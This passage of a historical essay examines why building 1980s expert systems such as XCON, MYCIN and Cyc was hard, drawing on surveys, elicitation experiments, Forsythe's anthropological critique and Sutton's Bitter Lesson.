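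Some of their other arguments are weaker. They cite arithmetic as a task in which chatbots that learned from examples did much worse than people who learned rules, but this rests on a 2023 study, and current models calculate well. They also cite a survey in which 61.8% of respondents thought human-level reasoning would need at least half its techniques to be symbolic, but this is mainly evidence of opinion in the field.

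The proposed store would consist of separate modules that a programmer could install as easily as any other software package. It would record each statement's source and the circumstances in which the statement holds. A nonprofit foundation would manage the store, and anyone could use it under an open licence. The proposal follows the example of Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained AI models, which succeeded partly because it made those models work in similar ways.

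Knowledge bases have never been easy to exchange. Chaudhri and colleagues want researchers to stop debating the ideal notation and build tools for sharing, but they concede that knowledge written in one notation generally stays tied to it. SRI's engineers took only a small part of Cyc and still had to rewrite some of it. Language models might do some of the translation between notations, though Chaudhri and colleagues consider their use in building general knowledge little explored.

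The proposal would also need people who can judge whether a formal statement is right, who were already scarce in 1980. Chaudhri and colleagues report that universities are now advertising fewer posts in knowledge representation and attracting fewer students to it, and that there is no plan to replace those who teach it when they retire.

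## Surveys, elicitation experiments and rival explanations

DENDRAL, MYCIN and Cyc were unusual projects, and most of the evidence about them comes from the people who built them. Companies built far more expert systems during the 1980s, many of them small. *Case research on knowledge acquisition* (Chan and Benbasat, 1991) cites a projection that the chemical company DuPont alone would be running over 2,000 by 1991. So many systems can't each have needed years of an expert's time, which makes it useful to know what their builders found difficult and how long the systems lasted.

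### What the builders found difficult

By 1988 the idea of the bottleneck was so common that Cullen and Bryman asked in a paper's title whether it was time to reassess it. Surveys of builders gave different answers. In *Implementation and Use of Expert Systems in Organizations*, Byrd (1992) surveyed knowledge engineers in private organizations and concluded that acquisition was indeed the bottleneck. *Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management*, which seems to draw on the same survey, reports 74 respondents.

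According to Nwana, Paton and colleagues (1991), in *Facilitating the Development of Knowledge Based Systems*, developers in a 1989 British survey by O'Neill and Morris did not consider elicitation a problem in itself, but had trouble interpreting, organizing and representing what they had collected. The same trouble arose with programs that applied legislation, where the knowledge was already in print.

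The British answer agrees with Buchanan and Shortliffe, who thought settling the concepts was the hardest part of the work. It is harder to reconcile with Byrd, who treated acquisition as separate from knowledge engineering and recommended giving the two jobs to different people. Both surveys recorded opinions, though, and by then anyone building an expert system had probably read that acquisition was the bottleneck.

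### What became of the systems

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, looked instead at what happened to the systems. Using a catalogue of commercial expert systems compiled in 1987, Gill traced a subset by telephone and collected detailed information on each. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving.

Gill found that the short-lived systems had generally not failed to meet their technical or economic goals. The reasons that mattered most were managerial:

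- Users did not accept the system.
- The organization could not keep the people who had developed it.
- The move from development to maintenance went badly.
- The organization's priorities changed.

This is the best evidence that the limit often lay outside the knowledge base. But the second and third reasons partly concern upkeep, which is part of acquisition. If the only person who understands 600 rules leaves, nobody can safely correct them, and the system becomes less accurate as the business changes. Digital avoided this by paying a permanent staff to maintain XCON, an expense few owners of a small system could have justified.

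The catalogue also listed only systems that had been built, so it probably left out projects that failed because the engineers couldn't get the knowledge out of the expert. Gill's study can therefore show why finished systems fell out of use, but not how many projects were never finished.

Published counts have the opposite bias. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, but people seldom publish papers about systems they have abandoned. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* surveyed British organizations directly and found that they used expert systems very little, often in routine roles.

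Bobrow and colleagues report that Digital almost cancelled XCON three times, because the words "expert system" had led people to expect expert performance from the first day and the prototype kept making mistakes. The system went on to take more than 50 person-years of work. Of some 2,500 rules added to the original system, a little under 40% made major refinements to its knowledge and 10% improved its output. The other half covered new types of computer or new tasks, such as laying out cables. A manager who looked only at the growing number of rules might therefore have overestimated how much the experts had left out.

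### A market that fell short

Expert systems also disappointed investors. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, reprints a 1985 forecast in which the market for AI products grows from $719 million that year to $4.2 billion in 1990. Gill put the real market at about a tenth of the $4 billion predicted. The shortfall was not necessarily a failure of expert systems, which accounted for only $810 million of the forecast. The largest item, $1.57 billion, was special computers for running AI programs, which customers could stop buying without giving up on rules.

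Gaines argues that much of the technology survived under other names. By 2000, companies were using "business rules", a layer of software between their databases and their staff that holds policies in terms a manager can read. One of the main products had grown out of an expert-system shell. Gaines calls this the Michie effect, after Donald Michie's observation that people stop regarding a technique as intelligent once they understand it.

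Some systems also did what their promoters had promised. At a fermentation plant run by the drug company Eli Lilly, an expert system took over one specialist's routine review of data, freeing 40 hours a month. When it detected a problem or its result was uncertain, it paged the specialist or an assistant. The staff called it "Phil in a box" after the specialist, who took early retirement in 1993.

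Customers may have had technical reasons to stay away, which complicates the market explanation. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a recollection of the industry's rise and fall, blames the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules, the inability to use large amounts of data, and the assumption that the rules already existed in experts' heads. Two of the three concern how knowledge got into the system. This is one observer's memory rather than a survey, but it suggests that the bottleneck can itself shrink a market, so the two explanations need not be rivals.

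### Comparing ways of asking

If elicitation was the hard part, a better way of questioning experts should have helped. Researchers borrowed several methods from psychology. Here is how five of them would work with an expert who chooses lamps for inspecting products in a factory:

| Method | What the expert does |
|---|---|
| Interview | Answers questions about how to choose a lamp |
| Talking aloud | Chooses a lamp for a real inspection and voices every thought along the way |
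| Twenty questions | Asks the engineer questions about an undisclosed inspection problem until the right lamp is clear |
| Card sorting | Sorts cards naming the lamps into piles, several times over, and explains what each pile has in common |
| Repertory grid | Compares three lamps, says how two are alike and the third differs, then rates every lamp on that quality |

The last three are indirect. In twenty questions, for instance, the engineer learns what matters to the expert from the questions the expert asks first. Nwana and colleagues note that card sorting and repertory grids mainly bring out facts and categories, while talking aloud mainly brings out procedures.

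In 1987 the psychologist Robert Hoffman proposed comparing methods by the number of informative statements they yield per minute of total effort, including preparing the session and analysing the results. Analysis time matters because an hour of talking aloud can produce a transcript that takes days to analyse, whereas the piles from a card sort are already organized.

The lamp expert in the table comes from a real trial, described in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*. Knowledge engineers used an ordinary interview, twenty questions and a card sort, separately extracted rules from the results, and then built an expert system. The interview and twenty questions produced about the same number of rules, and the card sort fewer. The engineers agreed with each other slightly more often about the rules from the interview. After they settled their disagreements, a smaller share of the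 twenty-questions rules proved usable in the system. When they mailed the agreed rules to the expert for approval, the methods showed no evident difference.

The trial used a single expert, so it can't establish which method is best. It does show that problems can arise after elicitation. Two engineers working from the same session could extract different rules, and some rules that everyone agreed on could not go into the program. A method that doubled the number of rules per hour would not have helped with either problem.

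Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1988), in *A formal evaluation of knowledge elicitation techniques for expert systems*, went further by running controlled comparisons. Nwana and colleagues credit this group with showing that a method's success depends on the kind of knowledge sought, the task and the expert's psychological make-up. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a wide review of the methods, similarly concluded that none was best in every case. It criticized system builders for relying too much on textbooks and on experts' own accounts of their problem-solving.

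Software could run some of these sessions without an engineer. ETS, a program from the mid-1980s, interviewed experts with a repertory grid and turned the ratings into rules. If an expert rated every lamp that shines from one side as good for showing scratches, ETS would infer a rule connecting the two. But if those lamps also happened to be the cheap ones, it could equally infer that cheap lamps show scratches. Nwana and colleagues report that ETS often produced spurious associations, and that it could elicit only simple classifications and little about causes, procedures or strategy.

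Little is known about whether this research changed practice. An editorial on the *problem of knowledge elicitation* said the slogan about the bottleneck had motivated "an army of research workers", but it was very unclear how industry was using their results, if at all. Chan and Benbasat cite a 1987 paper for the view that most engineers worked by intuition, and add that this had often been good enough.

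### Knowing more than one can tell

Feigenbaum attributed the difficulty to experts knowing more than they are aware of. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the general point in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), arguing that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognize a familiar face among thousands, for example, without being able to describe how.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus drew a more drastic conclusion in *Mind over Machine* (1986). On their account, people follow explicit rules mainly as beginners. A learner driver changes gear at a certain speed because an instructor said to, while an experienced driver has met so many similar situations that the right response comes without thinking. If that is how expertise works, an engineer who presses an expert for rules will get either the ones the expert learned as a beginner or reasons invented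 for the occasion, and a program built from them would be competent at best.

Some of the evidence fits. Business students' stated rules predicted their own grades worse than a regression did. XCON's experts tended to notice missing conditions only when they saw a bad layout, though Compton and Jansen's point about context would also explain this.

MYCIN is harder to reconcile with the Dreyfuses' claim that rules can never get beyond competence, because outside judges rated its prescriptions at least as highly as those of Stanford's specialists. The Dreyfuses could reply that MYCIN worked from written summaries, so a physician had already done the part of the job that requires trained perception. This is a fair point, but it limits their claim to perception and judgment at the bedside and excludes the step from findings to treatment, which is the expertise MYCIN's builders had tried to write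 down.

Tacit knowledge also can't explain why acquisition was so expensive for INTERNIST-1 and Project Halo, which took most of their knowledge from print.

Language models have since acquired much knowledge that people rarely state. This supports Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can put into words, and it is compatible with the Dreyfuses' objection to rules. But it undermines the inference that computers can't acquire knowledge that experts can't state.

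### Making knowledge instead of extracting it

In 1982 Mark Stefik, who had built the Unit Package, and the chip designer Lynn Conway questioned the idea, suggested by the word "acquisition", that the knowledge already exists and only has to be transferred. *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge* considered integrated circuit design, a field that was changing so fast that it hardly had a stable body of expertise.

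Chip designers had split into what Stefik and Conway called clans, which used different methods and kept them secret from rival firms. Within each clan, the work passed through four kinds of specialist. A system architect planned the chip's functions, a logic designer worked out the logic for them, a circuit designer chose the electrical components, and a layout designer drew the shapes to be printed on silicon. Most architects could not understand a layout, and most layout designers could not say what the whole chip did, so an engineer looking for an expert to interview would not have found one who knew the whole process.

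Conway and Carver Mead had dealt with this by redesigning the knowledge needed to design chips. Their 1980 textbook replaced the logic and circuit steps with one simpler step, so that one person could take a chip from plan to layout. Over a hundred universities were soon teaching courses based on it, and Stefik and Conway report that its users finished designs in substantially less time than other designers. They added "knowledge is an artifact, worthy of design" to the slogan "knowledge is power".

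They also gave a reason why the choice of concepts matters so much, using some arithmetic from Minsky. Imagine a problem that takes 20 steps with 10 options at each. Trying every path takes 10²⁰ attempts, which is hopeless. Now suppose somebody knows four intermediate goals, spaced evenly, that any good solution passes through. The problem becomes five searches of four steps each:

5 × 10⁴ = 50,000 attempts

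If the same four goals come at steps 16, 17, 18 and 19, the first search alone still takes 10¹⁶ attempts, so the benefit depends entirely on where the goals fall. Good concepts provide well-placed goals throughout a field. If a field's concepts divide it badly, an engineer who records them faithfully gets a knowledge base that is hard to write and slow to use.

The chip-design example is persuasive about what good concepts can do, but two leading designers devised those methods for people to learn, so it doesn't show that an ordinary knowledge engineer could do the same for a program. Chan and Benbasat's evidence is closer to everyday practice. They followed three projects in Vancouver, on negligence law, telephone line faults and wastewater treatment. Chan sat in on nearly all the sessions for the legal system, the Remoteness Advisor, which was meant to find precedents about how far down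 a chain of consequences a negligent person is liable.

The expert and the engineer came to the first session with different structures in mind, although extraction should have been easy in their case. The expert had spent 23 years on the subject and had published a theory of it. The engineer had practised law for ten years, and the two had already built one system together and often finished each other's sentences. The engineer wanted to begin by asking whether a negligent act had caused damage, while the expert preferred to ask about concrete things, such as the activity, the damage and the risk. As they worked, the engineer proposed categories that the book lacked. For example, they added radioactivity to a list of causes of damage that already included inflammable substances. Chan and Benbasat described the process as creative idea generation, which neither participant could fully explain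 afterwards.

The whole process took six sessions of about an hour and a half each. So modelling can create knowledge without being slow, at least when both people know the subject and the system's task is limited. Their shared vocabulary was probably a large part of the reason, and most engineers did not share one with their experts.

Xerox's Pride program helps engineers design the rollers and belts that move paper through a copier. Its builders found that no single person had the knowledge they wanted. According to Bobrow and colleagues, some of the company's engineers produced plausible designs but couldn't analyse them, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs. The project therefore combined the knowledge of two experts, one of each kind, in one program. One rule requires the free-turning roller in a pair to be more than 1.2 times as wide as the driven one, so Pride rejects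 a 55-millimetre roller paired with a 50-millimetre driven one. It then suggests widening the first roller or narrowing the second, and checks whether either change breaks another rule. In one test it found flaws in a real design and proposed a new one that avoided them.

Methods developed later in the 1980s made modelling a separate stage. KADS, the best known in Europe, has engineers describe an expert's work before they choose any notation. The description has four layers: the facts of the subject, the kinds of inference, the tasks, and the strategy. In KADS, the first condition of MYCIN's Rule 184, which only controlled the order of work, would be in a different layer from the medical conditions around it.

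The modelling view fits the British survey better than Feigenbaum's does, because it treats the difficulty as one of organizing knowledge rather than drawing it out of experts. But describing the bottleneck more accurately did not remove it. Nwana and colleagues complained that the guidance these methods gave on building a model was still fuzzy, and even KADS's separation of facts from control was controversial. If the engineer and the expert are partly inventing the knowledge, the expert's approval is also a weaker check on whether it is right, and only trials on real cases can settle that. INTERNIST-1's contributors had to find two published reports for each entry, a safeguard that a model produced in conversation lacks.

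### What the engineers left out

From 1986, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent several years observing engineers in AI laboratories in the United States. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she argued that their idea of knowledge was much narrower than an anthropologist's. The engineers treated knowledge as conscious, general and possible to write down, and assumed one expert could supply it. Forsythe saw it as partly unspoken, tied to a particular place and shared among people who work together. In her view, acquisition frustrated the engineers partly because they were looking for the wrong kind of knowledge, and their programs were brittle because they lacked so much practical and social knowledge.

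Forsythe described a later project to build a program that would explain migraine to patients. Its builders took their material largely from what physicians thought patients should know. Many people with severe new headaches secretly fear that they are dying, and the physicians' explanations did not address this fear. The patients could easily have told the builders about it, but nobody had regarded them as experts.

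Engineers made similar admissions. Stefik and Conway wrote that AI researchers sometimes considered acquisition a burden, "carried out under protest" so that they could study problem solving. Poulymenakou, Cornford and Whitley (1990), in *Pragmatic considerations for effective knowledge acquisition*, argued that the usual techniques were too restrictive for many business problems, especially managerial ones. Gill found that many systems were abandoned because users did not accept them. This is what we would expect if Forsythe was right, but users can also reject a program for other reasons.

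Gaines argued in *Social and Cognitive Processes in Knowledge Acquisition* that skilled people keep acquiring knowledge as they work, so collecting it once in a separate stage is a mistake. PEIRS, whose pathologist corrected the rules while signing reports, comes closest to what Gaines recommended.

The engineers had a reasonable defence. Every program leaves out almost everything, and PUFF worked well in daily use without any knowledge of how a lung laboratory runs, because a specialist read each report. Forsythe also mostly observed researchers, who had less reason than a company's engineers to care whether anyone used the result. The criticism is strongest for programs like MYCIN that required busy people to change how they worked, where a few days of watching physicians on the ward might have helped more than another hundred rules.

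### Programs that reasoned too slowly

Some builders had the knowledge they needed but couldn't use it quickly enough. Bobrow and colleagues distinguished three kinds of expert system by how explicitly and completely they represent their subject. "High road" programs hold the principles of a subject and can use them for several purposes. SOPHIE, for example, could work out from first principles the behavior of many kinds of devices and use the same knowledge to suggest which part of a faulty device had broken. Such programs were usually too slow for large practical problems, so most builders took a "middle road" and wrote rules that led straight from evidence to conclusion, as in MYCIN.

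This choice made knowledge acquisition harder. Direct rules cover only the faults somebody thought of, while a few principles about how a circuit works can also cover faults that nobody has listed. Builders therefore took on some of the labour of writing rules in exchange for fast inference. The Pittsburgh group had made the same trade when it replaced its network of causes with lists of findings.

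Slowness could also ruin a system directly. The Dipmeter Advisor, built by the oilfield company Schlumberger, interpreted measurements of the tilt of rock layers in a borehole. Its first version, ready in 1980, was slow and unwieldy. Bobrow and colleagues thought it had only negative value because it held up the experts it was meant to help. Schlumberger finished a new version in 1983.

That recovery suggests a limit to the explanation. Faster computers and better engineering rescued the Dipmeter Advisor within a few years, as they had XCON, without new knowledge. If inference had been the main obstacle for most systems, cheaper computing should have removed it by the 1990s, yet Cyc's builders were still writing entries by hand long after that. However, faster machines don't help much with the most expressive notations. Gaines notes that inference in even moderately expressive notations is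 intractable in the worst case, meaning that the time required can grow explosively with the size of the problem.

### The Bitter Lesson

Cheaper computing is also the basis of a sweeping argument against hand-built knowledge. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, argued that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. In his account, this helps at first, but then progress levels off and the built-in knowledge gets in the way. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, overtake the handcrafted ones. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

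Gaines had noticed part of the pattern in 2000, though he did not draw Sutton's conclusion. By then automatic translation was free on the web, speech recognition was an ordinary office product, and the computer Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions on special hardware. Gaines did not count this kind of search as an AI method, and thought it offered little insight into how people play.

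On Sutton's account, the bottleneck was real, but making hand entry ten times faster would only have delayed the moment when learning overtook it. The best support for this is everyday knowledge, which language models acquired without needing Cyc's entries. Nothing in the record of faster entry tools, from TEIRESIAS to DARPA's trials, suggests that they could have kept pace with learning.

The argument is much weaker as an explanation of what limited systems at the time. Digital could not have trained a large model on its orders in 1979, because neither the computing power nor the methods existed. MYCIN's builders had no store of suitable cases, so without written rules they would have had no system. Michalski's soybean study did compare learning with experts' stated rules in that period. The experts' rules did worse, but that may have been because of how the researchers scored them.

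Human knowledge arguably remained important too. Grandmasters helped Deep Blue's builders tune how it evaluated positions. Language models learn from text, so they depend on the enormous effort people have put into writing down what they know, though nobody did so to train models. The models removed the need for an engineer to translate that text into a formal notation.

Some rules are decisions made by people, so a program could not discover them for itself. A committee decides the doses in a cancer protocol of the kind ONCOCIN followed. A tax rate changes on the day a law takes effect, so a program could not infer the new rate from last year's returns. The business rules that Gaines described are mostly of this kind. A program can learn to read such a rule instead of having an engineer encode it, but it still has to get the rule from the people who made it, and somebody has to notice when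 they change it.
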